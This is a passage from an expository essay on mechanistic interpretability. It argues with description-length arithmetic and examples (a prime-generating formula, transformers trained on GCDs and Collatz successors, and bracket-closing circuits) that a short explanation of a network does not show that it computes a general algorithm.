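# Why a short explanation of a neural network does not show that it computes a general algorithm

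## Short explanations and general algorithms

Mechanistic interpretability is the area of machine-learning research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples, but nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Researchers can read every parameter and intermediate value and still not know how the network turns its input into its output.

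A network explanation is a stated procedure that researchers claim reproduces what a neural network, or some part of it, computes. The procedure might be a formula, a few lines of pseudocode, or a description of a circuit, which is the subset of the network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. Researchers have not agreed on what such an explanation must contain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and lists among its working assumptions that circuits implement algorithms that humans can understand to some degree.

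People who call something an algorithm often claim more than anyone has checked. A general algorithm computes the target function, which is the function the network ought to compute, on every input of a stated domain, including inputs that nobody has tried. A heuristic gives the right answer on many inputs without computing the target function. The evidence for an explanation comes from its covered inputs, the ones on which somebody has compared it with the network. New inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution if they come from a different source. Researchers often extend an explanation from the covered inputs to the whole domain by arguing that it is so short, and fits so many cases, that the network must be running a general algorithm.

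### Counting the length of an explanation

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in a given description language. This length depends on the language, because someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for a table of their choice, giving that table a very short description. Comparisons of length are therefore meaningful only within one language chosen beforehand, and the discussion from here on assumes such a language.

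A two-part code gives a fair measure of length for an explanation that is almost right. The code consists of a rule and a list of the cases that the rule gets wrong, with their correct outputs, and its length is the sum of both parts. A vague rule is short, but its list of errors is long. Spelling out every case removes the errors but makes the rule as long as a lookup table, which stores the output for each input.

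*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, does the same kind of sum for a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 possible settings. Without an explanation, each output carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. Stating that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit. Because an OR gate outputs TRUE three times in four on random inputs, each observed TRUE then carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, of surprise. The total for explanation and surprise together drops to 107.25 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half. Stating this gate by gate brings the explanation to 23 bits and leaves no surprise in the outputs, since "X or not X" is always true.

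The 23-bit explanation in this example is a proof that holds for all 256 inputs, so we don't need to infer its generality from its shortness. That inference becomes necessary, and risky, when an explanation covers only part of the domain.

### Why a short rule looks like the real computation

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, starting at 41 and ending at 1601. Suppose a network's task is to take a whole number n and return the smallest prime that is at least n² + n + 41. A researcher tests the network on all forty inputs from 0 to 39, finds every answer correct, and offers the explanation that the network squares n, adds n, and adds 41.

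Suppose the description language is a small programming language with 32 symbols, each taking 5 bits. The symbols cover digits, variables, arithmetic signs, an end mark, and whatever loops and comparisons require. The formula n×n+n+41 with its end mark takes nine symbols, or 45 bits. It reproduces the behaviour exactly, so there are no errors to list. A lookup table of the same behaviour needs 11 bits per entry, because the largest value, 1601, is less than 2¹¹ = 2048. Its forty entries take 440 bits, so the formula is about a tenth as long as the table.

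A 45-bit description can specify at most 2⁴⁵ different rules, but the table can be filled in 2⁴⁴⁰ ways. If the entries were random, the chance that any rule of that length would reproduce them all would be at most 2⁴⁵/2⁴⁴⁰, or one in 2³⁹⁵. This bound holds even if a researcher searches every rule of that length and keeps the best one. The match is therefore not a coincidence, but that does not show that the formula captures the network's real computation or will keep matching it beyond the table.

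Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that it is no coincidence that researchers look for simple, compact and general algorithms. They suggest that the principles that describe a task briefly may well be the ones an effective learner uses to solve it, and they cite evidence that both humans and artificial networks learn in ways consistent with compression. On this view, a short explanation both rules out chance and fits what we know about how networks learn. Still, they conclude cautiously that showing a model has internalised an algorithm "might lend some confidence" that it will handle instances nobody has observed.

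I think the guarded wording is right, and the counting argument itself shows why.

This counting argument rules out only the possibility that the outputs are random. It is not evidence for or against other orderly procedures that return the same forty values. A theorem called the Occam bound does turn this kind of counting into a guarantee, but only for new inputs from the same source as those the explanation covers.

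The formula is a heuristic for this task because it fails for some values of n. At n = 40, it gives 40 × 41 + 41 = 41 × 41 = 1681, but the correct answer is the next prime, 1693. More generally, it fails whenever n or n + 1 is a positive multiple of 41, because its value is then a multiple of 41 larger than 41 and so cannot be prime.

Correcting the failure in the two-part code takes 6 bits to identify one input among forty-one and 11 bits to give the correct value, so the code grows only from 45 bits to 62, compared with 451 for the longer table. A correct procedure would compute the formula and then step upwards until it reaches a prime, which might take another thirty-odd symbols, or about 150 to 200 bits. Those extra bits don't improve accuracy on the inputs from 0 to 39, so a researcher who minimises length will prefer the heuristic to the algorithm. The correct procedure gives the shorter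 description only when the list of errors has grown to about ten entries. Minimising length can therefore find the right answer here, but only after somebody has tested the inputs on which the heuristic fails.

### Simplicity as a criterion in interpretability

Interpretability researchers have good reason to want short explanations, because people learn little from a complete record of every multiplication in a network, even though it is perfectly accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use this example in *Evaluating Explanations* to show why simplicity matters. Their framework takes a list of explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science. These are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. By these criteria, the full record is accurate and precise but not simple. They consider simplicity one of the three most important virtues, along with fruitfulness (success on new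 data) and being hard to vary.

They also distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation posits, its description length, and its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently, and they write that the right one for interpretability is an open question. Their test for being hard to vary comes close to a two-part code. An explanation passes if no small edit increases its log accuracy minus its complexity. If the sign is reversed and both terms are measured in bits, the quantity to minimise is the length of the explanation plus the number of bits needed to encode the data given the explanation.

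Both terms concern data that the researcher already has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define accuracy as the probability of the data used to build the explanation, and fruitfulness as the probability of data that were not available at the time. The formula for primes is very short and perfectly accurate on its forty inputs, but it has no fruitfulness at n = 40. One merit of their framework is that it lists simplicity and fruitfulness separately, so it does not imply that a simple explanation will succeed on new data.

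Other researchers build description length directly into their methods. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original. The method aims to use as few components as possible to reproduce the output on any given input, and to make each component as simple as possible. The idealised description length for one input is a sum over the active components. Each active component takes log₂ C bits to name, where C is the total number of components, plus α bits for every unit of its rank, where α is the precision in bits and rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the component's weight matrices act.

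Suppose there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits, and each rank adds 8 bits at 8-bit precision. Two rank-one components that always act together take 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits to describe separately, but only 10 + 16 = 26 bits if they are merged into one. Minimising description length therefore determines what counts as a single mechanism. Braun and colleagues think a decomposition that meets their criteria would justify claiming to have found the network's underlying mechanisms. In three toy models, they recovered the known mechanisms with a small error.

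However, they count the active components on the training distribution, which matters when we ask about new inputs. Suppose the network for primes does contain a part that steps up to the next prime. This part never changes an output on the inputs from 0 to 39. It would still appear among the components, because the components must add up to the whole network, but a description of those forty computations could leave it out.

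Braun and colleagues also describe how a short description can be misleading even on the inputs it covers. Someone could take a set of expert networks, each good at one of the original network's tasks but unrelated to its workings, and add one last component so that they all sum to the original network's parameters. A single expert would then suffice for any input. To exclude such cases, they require that inactive components can be removed partly, and in any combination, without changing the output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, strengthen the test by choosing the removals adversarially, to change the output as much as possible, and apply it to a language model with 67 million parameters. The stronger test still varies the components that remain in the network, not the kind of text it receives.

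Appeals to length have become more explicit over time. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes two first principles for the field, compositionality and minimum description length, and treats shortening an explanation as a measurable improvement. It also acknowledges that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing power and so model human readers poorly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a zip file is shorter than the original file but does not obviously help anyone understand it.

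### Faithfulness and task correctness

Inferring a general algorithm from a short explanation assumes that, on new inputs, the explanation matches the network (faithfulness) and the network matches its target function (task correctness). If both hold across the domain, the explanation states a general algorithm. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and three hypothetical networks show how one can hold without the other. All three return the same correct primes for n from 0 to 39, and the same 45-bit formula describes them on those inputs.

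| What the network does | Output at n = 40 | Is the formula faithful there? | Is the network correct there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluates n² + n + 41 | 1681 | Yes | No |
| Evaluates the formula, then steps up to the next prime if necessary | 1693 | No | Yes |
| Looks up one of forty stored values, and returns 0 for any other input | 0 | No | No |

A researcher who tests only the explanation against the network would not notice that the network that evaluates the formula gives wrong answers, because the explanation describes that network perfectly. The same problem occurs in a trained transformer that predicts greatest common divisors by a short but incomplete rule. The network that steps up to the next prime does the task correctly, so a researcher who checks only its answers might never discover that the explanation had stopped describing it.

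The network with forty stored values is a structured lookup table. Its entries follow a pattern, so nine symbols are enough to describe them all. We therefore cannot tell from a short description of a network's outputs whether it calculates them or retrieves stored ones.

Mechanistic interpretability helps by examining the inside of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. Forty stored values and a multiplication should look different when the intermediate steps are compared. But explanatory faithfulness is defined over a particular distribution of data, so it too covers only some inputs. Geiger and colleagues raise the same worry about methods that search a network for a variable in a proposed algorithm, because the variable may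 exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child learning to compare pairs. The child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ, rather than one of each. If she succeeds, one might suppose that she judges each pair and then compares the judgements. This procedure would work just as well for arrows pointing up and down. If she fails with arrows, the researchers would conclude that the original test had not probed the general ability, however well the procedure described her earlier answers.

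### Length and generality vary separately

A procedure can be short or long, and it can be general or not, and all four combinations occur:

| | General on the stated domain | Not general |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | The 23-bit account of ARC's circuit, for all 256 inputs | n² + n + 41, as a rule for finding primes |
| **Long** | A complete table for a patternless function of eight true-or-false inputs | A list of memorised random labels, with nothing to say about new cases |

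A lookup table can be long but general, even though people usually think of tables as the opposite of algorithms. If a function of eight true-or-false inputs has no pattern, its 256 outputs take about 256 bits to write down, and no significantly shorter procedure exists. The table is still correct on every input. ARC accepts that a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that memorises facts if no other explanation has a lower total cost. Whether a table is general depends on the domain. The forty stored primes are a complete solution if n only ranges from 0 to 39, but a partial one if n can also be 40.

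## A transformer that predicts greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both without a remainder. For 12 and 18, it is 6. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers to compute it. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, turn one sequence of symbols into another. Charton found three short rules that reproduce almost every answer these networks give, including the wrong answers they give for most divisors.

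The standard network has four layers and represents each symbol internally as a list of 512 numbers. Each input is a pair of integers drawn uniformly between 1 and 1,000,000 and written as digits in some base B, with a plus sign before each integer. In base 10, the pair (160, 120) becomes + 1 6 0 + 1 2 0, and the correct output is + 4 0. Charton generated new pairs throughout training. Since there are 10¹² possible pairs, test pairs almost never repeat training pairs.

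He tested each network on two sets of pairs. The natural test set contains 100,000 pairs drawn the same way as the training pairs, so accuracy on it measures how often the network is right about a random pair. The stratified test set contains about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100, and the score is the number of these GCDs that the network predicts correctly. The best base-10 network reached 84.7% accuracy on the natural set but predicted only 13 of the 100 GCDs correctly.

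### Three rules for right and wrong answers

Charton sorted the answers by the true GCD of the pair, k, and summarised them in three rules:

1. The network gives the same answer, f(k), for almost all (99.9%) of the pairs whose GCD is k.
2. The correct answers, where f(k) = k, are products of primes that divide the base.
3. f(k) is the largest correct answer that divides k.

The primes that divide 10 are 2 and 5. The thirteen GCDs that the base-10 network predicts correctly are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. The following pairs show what the rules imply for three GCDs.

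| Pair | True GCD | What the final digits reveal | Answer under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 554,640 and 178,335 | 15 | Both are multiples of 5, but the second is odd | 5 |
| 300,027 and 512,351 | 7 | Neither is a multiple of 2 or 5 | 1 |
| 346,820 and 624,140 | 20 | Both are multiples of 20, and neither is a multiple of 40 | 20 |

In Charton's tests, the base-10 network gave these answers for every pair with a GCD of 15, 7 or 20, to the nearest percent.

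The rules can be made even shorter, because the thirteen values are exactly the divisors of 400 that don't exceed 100. For any pair whose true GCD is at most 100, the base-10 network therefore returns the GCD of the two inputs and 400. If the true GCD is 15, the network returns the GCD of 15 and 400, which is 5. If the true GCD is 32, it returns 16.

The base matters because it determines which divisors can be recognized from a number's final digits. In a decimal number, the digits before the last one contribute a multiple of 10, so the last digit alone determines whether the number is a multiple of 2 or 5. The last two digits determine divisibility by 4 and 25, because both divide 100. In general, if f divides Bⁿ, a number written in base B is a multiple of f exactly when its last n digits form a multiple of f. Testing for divisibility by 16 in base 10 takes four digits, because 10,000 is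 the smallest power of 10 that 16 divides. No fixed number of final digits is enough to determine whether a decimal number is a multiple of 3 or 7.

Charton inferred this mechanism from inputs and outputs, without examining the network's parameters, so the evidence establishes behavioural faithfulness but doesn't show that the network's intermediate steps match the mechanism's. Changing the base is a good test of the mechanism because it changes the digits but not the mathematical task. In base 2, the network predicts powers of two, which it could do by counting the zeros at the end of each number. It returns 1 when the true GCD is 15, whereas the base-10 network returns 5. In base 11, the best network predicts only 2 GCDs correctly and has an accuracy of 61.8%. In base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, it predicts 38 correctly and has an accuracy of 96.8%.

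Network size made little difference. In base 30, a one-layer network with fewer than 300,000 parameters scored 93.3%, and a 24-layer network with 714 million scored 93.4%. A shortage of parameters therefore probably does not explain the missing divisors.

### Euclid's algorithm is shorter and general

A general algorithm for this task has been known since antiquity. Euclid's algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder. It then does the same with the smaller number and the remainder, and continues until the remainder is zero. The last divisor is the GCD. For the pair with a GCD of 15 in the table above, the steps are:

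- 554,640 = 3 × 178,335 + 19,635
- 178,335 = 9 × 19,635 + 1,620
- 19,635 = 12 × 1,620 + 195
- 1,620 = 8 × 195 + 60
- 195 = 3 × 60 + 15
- 60 = 4 × 15 + 0

Euclid's algorithm finds that the greatest common divisor of 554,640 and 178,335 is 15. The first step subtracts three times 178,335 from 554,640, which leaves 19,635. Any number that divides both 554,640 and 178,335 also divides 19,635, and any number that divides both 178,335 and 19,635 also divides 554,640, so the greatest common divisor stays the same. Each later step preserves it for the same reason. The remainders keep shrinking, so the algorithm always ends. It works for every pair of positive whole numbers in every base.

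Euclid's algorithm takes roughly fifteen symbols, or 75 bits, in the 32-symbol language used earlier for the prime formula. Describing the base-10 network's behaviour in that language requires the same loop plus the number 400. The general algorithm therefore has the shorter description, but the network doesn't run it.

A two-part code would still select the right explanation if the covered inputs were random pairs. To describe the base-10 network's outputs on 100,000 such pairs, Euclid's algorithm would need a list of about 15,300 exceptions, one for each wrong answer. The three rules would need only about a hundred, based on the 99.9% figure. But if a researcher checked only pairs whose GCD is one of the thirteen that the network predicts correctly, Euclid's algorithm would match almost every output and be the shorter explanation. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network computes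 GCDs in general, even though it gets every pair with a GCD of 3 wrong.

The three rules stay short even though they cover the failures, because the wrong answers follow the same pattern as the right ones.

### How thirteen GCDs give 84.7% accuracy

Small GCDs are much more common than large ones. The probability that two random whole numbers have a GCD of k is

P(gcd = k) = 6/(π²k²).

Two random integers are both multiples of k with probability 1/k², and after division by k they have no common factor with probability 6/π², or about 0.608. So about 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1, 15% have a GCD of 2, and one pair in about 15,500 has a GCD of 97.

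For the thirteen GCDs that the base-10 network predicts correctly, the probabilities add up to

0.6079 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/25 + 1/64 + … + 1/10,000) = 0.6079 × 1.3874 ≈ 84.3%.

The best of six networks reached a measured accuracy of 84.7%. An appendix to Charton's paper gives a theoretical value of 88.6% for base 10, but the direct sum is lower and much closer to the measurement. Learning more powers of 2 and 5 would hardly help, because even learning every product of powers of 2 and 5 would give only 84.4%.

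These failures are in-distribution. Most of the 87 missing GCDs are rare in the natural test set, but a GCD of 3 occurs in 6.8% of random pairs and accounts for more than two fifths of the errors. The base-10 network answered 1 for these pairs, even though each of Charton's epochs of 300,000 training examples contained about 20,000 of them.

Charton concludes that a plain accuracy score can be misleading for arithmetic, because networks that predict only a handful of GCDs can score 95% on unseen random pairs. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, count correct GCDs for the same reason. But the count has the opposite weakness, because it gives a GCD of 97 as much weight as a GCD of 1. A researcher needs both scores to know how often the network is right and how much of the domain it handles.

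### A longer list of known divisors

The networks learn to predict new GCDs in batches. In base 30, the network first predicted 17 GCDs correctly, each a product of one number from {1, 2, 4}, one from {1, 3, 9} and one from {1, 5}. Around epoch 50 it added 25, 50, 75 and 100. Around epoch 220 it added 8, 24, 40 and 72, and at epoch 660 it added 27 and 54, for a total of 27. The three rules held at every stage.

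With large bases, the list can grow to include primes that don't divide the base. One base-1000 network predicted 13 GCDs after 84 epochs, then made no visible progress for about a hundred epochs. Between epochs 188 and 193, its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%, and by epoch 220 it predicted 22 GCDs. Charton relates this to grokking, a sudden improvement after a long plateau in training. His second rule then has to allow small primes as well as divisors of the base, but the other two rules don't change.

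How often the training examples repeat also affects how many GCDs a network learns to predict. In base 1000 with uniformly drawn numbers, Charton and Kempe found that networks trained on about a billion pairs, each used once, predicted 27 GCDs on average. Networks trained for just as long on 25 million distinct pairs, each repeated about 42 times, predicted 62. The average rose to 69 when a random set of 50,000 pairs made up a quarter of the training examples and the other pairs appeared only a few times each.

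Changing which numbers appear in training helped even more. Under uniform sampling, 90% of the numbers are larger than 100,000, so an easy pair such as (6, 9) almost never occurs. Charton therefore drew numbers log-uniformly, which makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. In another experiment, he sampled the GCDs log-uniformly too, so that a GCD of k appeared with probability proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². The test sets still used uniformly drawn numbers.

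| Training data | Correct GCDs, base 10 | Accuracy, base 10 | Most correct GCDs in any base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform numbers | 13 | 84.7% | 38 |
| Log-uniform numbers | 48 | 97.6% | 73 |
| Log-uniform numbers and GCDs | 65 | 94.3% | 91 |

The networks that predict 91 GCDs still miss the nine primes from 59 to 97. For a pair with a GCD of 59, the third rule gives 1, as it did for a GCD of 7 in the original base-10 network. A slightly different distribution of GCDs raised the best count to 92.

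In base 10, training on log-uniform GCDs raised the number of GCDs the network predicted correctly from 48 to 65 but lowered its accuracy on random pairs from 97.6% to 94.3%. The drop in accuracy was extreme in base 2, where the network predicted 17 GCDs correctly but scored only 16.5% on random pairs. It had seen too few examples with a GCD of 1, the most common answer, to learn to predict it.

Charton describes the procedure as a sieve. Whenever the network learns to test for a new prime, it splits each existing class of pairs into those that are multiples of the prime and those that aren't. He expects it to learn every GCD eventually. A complete sieve would be correct on the whole domain, but it would need all 78,498 primes below one million and their powers. The networks he trained learned far fewer. Each extra prime makes a network right more often and its explanation slightly longer,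 whereas Euclid's algorithm needs no list of primes.

### Balanced training partly breaks the explanation

When Charton made every GCD from 1 to 100 equally common in the base-10 training data, the network still sorted pairs into the same classes as before, but its answer for each class changed from one epoch to the next.

One class contains the pairs whose GCD is not a multiple of 2 or 5 (1, 3, 7, 9, 11 and so on). Under natural sampling, 1 is by far the most common GCD in this class, so it is the best single answer, but under balanced sampling no answer is better than another. The network answered 1 for the whole class at epoch 266 and 73 at epoch 268. Between those epochs, its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 4%, while the number of GCD values it predicted correctly stayed at about 14. A description of the classes remained accurate, but the rule that picks the largest known divisor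 no longer gave the network's answer.

The explanation fit the network even less well in base 1000. By epoch 400, the network gave 18 different answers for pairs in the class that contains a GCD of 1, and no single answer made up more than 13% of its predictions. Charton calls its predictions at this point neither deterministic nor interpretable.

Yet the number of GCDs the network predicted continued to rise, reaching 95 of the hundred by epoch 740. Some networks with larger bases reached 99. The network was least accurate on the smallest GCDs, with 43% of answers correct for a GCD of 1, 74% for 2 and 85% for 3. Since most random pairs have one of these GCDs, its accuracy on the natural test set could have been at most about 60%, lower than the original base-10 network's.

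The explanation's faithfulness and the network's correctness diverged during training. The three rules almost perfectly described the network that correctly predicted 13 GCDs, but they failed for a network that correctly predicted 95. A researcher who judged the two networks by how well a short rule describes them would prefer the one that predicts far fewer GCDs correctly.

### The same pattern in Collatz sequences

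GCDs are a fairly simple target, because the network only has to sort pairs into classes and give one answer for each class. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) found a similar pattern in a task with millions of possible outputs. The task comes from the Collatz sequence, where the number after n is n/2 if n is even and (3n + 1)/2 if n is odd.

Their networks take an odd number and predict its "long Collatz successor", which is computed with two loops. The first loop replaces n with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and the second halves that result until it is odd. Starting from 13, the first loop runs once and gives 20, and the second runs twice, giving 10 and then 5, so the successor of 13 is 5. Starting from 11, the first loop runs twice, giving 17 and 26, and the second runs once, giving 13.

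The first loop has length k and the second has length k′. Both lengths depend only on the last few binary digits of the starting number. The length k is the number of 1s at the end, so 13 (1101 in binary) has k = 1 and 11 (1011) has k = 2. Among random odd numbers, a given pair of lengths occurs with probability 1/2^(k+k′), so long loops are rare.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million odd numbers below 10¹². Total accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. They grouped the test numbers by their remainder after division by a power of two, 2^p. For large enough p, each network was either more than 95% or less than 1% accurate on each group. For instance, the base-11 network was almost always right when the remainder after division by 16 was 1, 9 or 11, and almost always wrong for the other five odd remainders.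 Those three of the eight groups make up 37.5% of the inputs, close to the network's total accuracy of 37%.

These groups correspond to particular loop lengths. The base-11 network had learned the numbers for which the second loop runs once and the first runs once or twice. Networks using other bases learned the same groups in the same order, starting with the shortest loops, although some got much further than others. In the GCD experiments, by contrast, the base determined which answers the network learned first.

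The errors also followed a pattern. When a number needed a longer loop than the network had learned, the network usually used the longest loop it had learned. The base-11 network would therefore turn 13 into 10, because it stops after a single halving. Charton and Narayanan conclude that the arithmetic is easy for these networks and that working out how often to repeat it is hard. They write that the models "do not learn a general algorithm, valid for all inputs".

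The near-perfect accuracy within each learned group supports this reading, as does the finding that most errors are correct calculations with the wrong loop length. But the difficulty of finding the loop lengths depends on how the numbers are written. When Charton and Narayanan trained networks to predict only the two lengths, those using bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 scored 100%, because the relevant binary digits are easy to read off in these bases. Networks using odd bases predicted that both lengths were one for every input and scored 25%, although many had done much better on the full task. Charton and Narayanan suspect that training gets stuck on this easy answer, so the low score may reflect the training target as much as the loops.

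The rarity of some loop lengths in training doesn't alone explain the failures. Training on more examples of rare GCDs had greatly improved the earlier networks. But when Charton and Narayanan made long first loops more common in training, accuracy in odd bases fell to nearly zero. Accuracy rose slightly in some even bases and fell in others.

Even the best networks fail on a definite class of inputs. The base-24 network made 243 errors on 100,000 test numbers, so a test of 200 random inputs would more likely than not show no errors. But the network never gave a correct answer for a number whose binary form ends in eleven or more 1s. Charton and Narayanan point out that ordinary computer programs also have limits, such as a maximum size for whole numbers. But a size limit lies at the edge of the range, whereas the numbers this network gets wrong, starting with 2,047, 4,095 and 6,143, occur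 at regular intervals throughout it.

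## Bracket tasks that a short rule solves only on familiar inputs

Charton and Narayanan worked out their networks' rules by comparing inputs with outputs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead found a rule by tracing the connections inside a network one at a time. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, where weights are the parameters that connect one part of a network to another. In the sparsest of these networks, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so a person can follow a computation from start to finish.

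In one task, the network has to close a Python list. Python lists use square brackets and can contain other lists. For example, `[a, b, c]` is flat and `[ [a, b], [c, d] ]` is nested. After the last element, the network has to predict one closing bracket for a flat list and two for a nested list.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues used an algorithm that searches for the smallest set of nodes that can still perform the task when all other nodes are frozen at their average values over the training data. A node is roughly one neuron or one channel, where a channel holds a single number that other parts of the network can read. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. After some simplification by hand, the circuit for closing lists has 7 nodes and 4 edges.

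### Detecting, averaging and thresholding

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or a bracket. The circuit first detects opening brackets by adding up three channels that the opening bracket's token sets. The sum is high at opening brackets.

The circuit then uses an attention head to average this number over the context, which is all the text the network has read so far. A transformer's attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones by averaging over the tokens, and they can give some tokens more weight than others. This head gives every token almost the same weight, so its output is proportional to the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens.

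In the last step, an attention head in a later layer compares this average with a fixed threshold by dividing its attention between the text and a fixed alternative, called an attention sink. When the average is low, the sink gets nearly all the attention and the head has no effect, so the network predicts one closing bracket. When the average is high, the text gets more attention than the sink, and the head makes the network predict two.

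The whole rule is that the network predicts two closing brackets when b/n is greater than a threshold t, where b is the number of opening brackets in the context and n is the number of tokens in it.

A general algorithm for this task would keep a running depth, adding 1 at each opening bracket and subtracting 1 at each closing bracket. The circuit's rule instead divides the number of opening brackets by the length of the context and ignores closing brackets. Gao and colleagues label this average "nesting depth", but it measures how densely opening brackets occur in the text.

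### When a nested list has a lower average than a flat one

To see why the difference matters, suppose the detector is 1 at every opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.09. A flat list has one opening bracket. Each nested list in this example contains one inner list, so it has two opening brackets.

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted closing brackets | Correct number |
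|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list, short context | 1 | 12 | 0.083 | 1 | 1 |
| Nested list, short context | 2 | 12 | 0.167 | 2 | 2 |
| Nested list, long context | 2 | 40 | 0.050 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat list after a comment with two unmatched opening brackets | 3 | 20 | 0.150 | 2 | 1 |

The nested list in the long context has a lower average than the flat list in the short context, so any threshold low enough to recognise the nested list would also misclassify the flat one.

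The rule gives the right answer for flat lists when 1/n is below the threshold and for nested lists when 2/n is above it. With a threshold of 0.09, it gets both kinds right for contexts of 12 to 22 tokens. Raising or lowering the threshold moves this range, but its longest context is always about twice as long as its shortest. A researcher who tested only contexts of 12 to 22 tokens would see no errors and could easily conclude that the network counts depth.

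### Both predicted failures occur

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of failure from the circuit and then produced them in the network. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list, the network closed the list with two brackets. When they made a nested list very long, the network closed it with only one. They call the second failure context dilution, because the extra tokens dilute the average. It affected the full network as well as the isolated circuit, and it tracked the fall in the averaged value.

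Gao and colleagues report that dilution also misled dense models of similar capability, which are ordinary networks with almost all their weights nonzero. People use dense models in practice because weight-sparse ones need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to reach the same capability. The shared error suggests that dense models also rely on some kind of average, although a different mechanism could produce the same mistake. Gao and colleagues do not report whether the misleading comment also fooled dense models.

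On long lists, the explanation remains faithful to the network, but the network gets the task wrong. The hypothetical network that evaluates n² + n + 41 fails in the same way at n = 40. The short explanation of the list-closing circuit did not show that the network runs a general algorithm, but it was valuable because the researchers could use it to predict which inputs would break the network and then check.

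### The parts that four edges leave out

The count of 4 edges describes the circuit after researchers simplified it. Its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The simplified version also omits 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 edges.

Gao and colleagues removed the layer 3 channels because those channels do nearly the same thing as the averaging head in layer 2, and scaled up the layer 2 output to compensate. To check this, they replaced layer 3's contribution with a fixed multiple of layer 2's, plus a constant. This raised the network's prediction error on ordinary code by 0.0007 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. Layer 3's contribution is therefore mostly, but not entirely, redundant.

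The method for testing circuits is also limited, because freezing a node at its average is a weaker test than replacing it with values it takes on other training examples. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass the stricter test. They are "reasonably confident" in their account of how the network closes lists, but only for the inputs in their task. The successful predictions about long lists and misleading comments are better evidence for the account than its size, because a wrong account would probably have predicted the wrong failures.

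### Two rules that agree on every training string

In the list-closing network, the researchers could see the rule and work out where it would fail. This is harder when two short rules fit all the covered inputs equally well. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation by training 270 small transformers to label strings of round brackets as true or false, using training strings that two rules label identically.

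The counting rule labels a string true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Brackets in correct arithmetic or program code follow the nesting rule. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The counting rule requires o(n) = c(n), and the nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

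| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | True | True | Training |
| `()))` | False | False | Training |
| `())(()` | True | False | Only in the test on new strings |

The string `())(()` has three opening and three closing brackets, so it satisfies the counting rule. But after three symbols it has one opening bracket and two closing ones, so it breaks the nesting rule.

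The training set contained 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets, and each network trained on every string five times. Half the strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on other strings of this kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings that satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Each network's score was the share of these strings it labelled false, so a network that follows the nesting rule scores 100% and one that follows the counting rule scores 0%.

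The two rules are equally accurate on the familiar strings, and the counting rule is shorter because it has one fewer condition. A researcher who chose the explanation with the shortest two-part code would therefore pick the counting rule for all 270 networks.

That choice would be exactly right for 66 of the networks, which labelled all 1,000 new strings true. Another 28 scored at least 90%, close to the nesting rule, but only three followed it perfectly. Eighteen networks used neither rule and judged the new strings by their first symbol.

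When Li and colleagues plotted the networks by their answers on the new strings, these three kinds of behaviour formed clusters. They take this as evidence that networks tend to follow one rule or another instead of a blend. But the remaining 158 networks, more than half of the total, meet none of these strict criteria, and many of them follow a rule only approximately.

### Depth and weight decay change the rule

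The number of layers had a large effect on which rule a network learned. Li and colleagues trained 90 networks at each depth.

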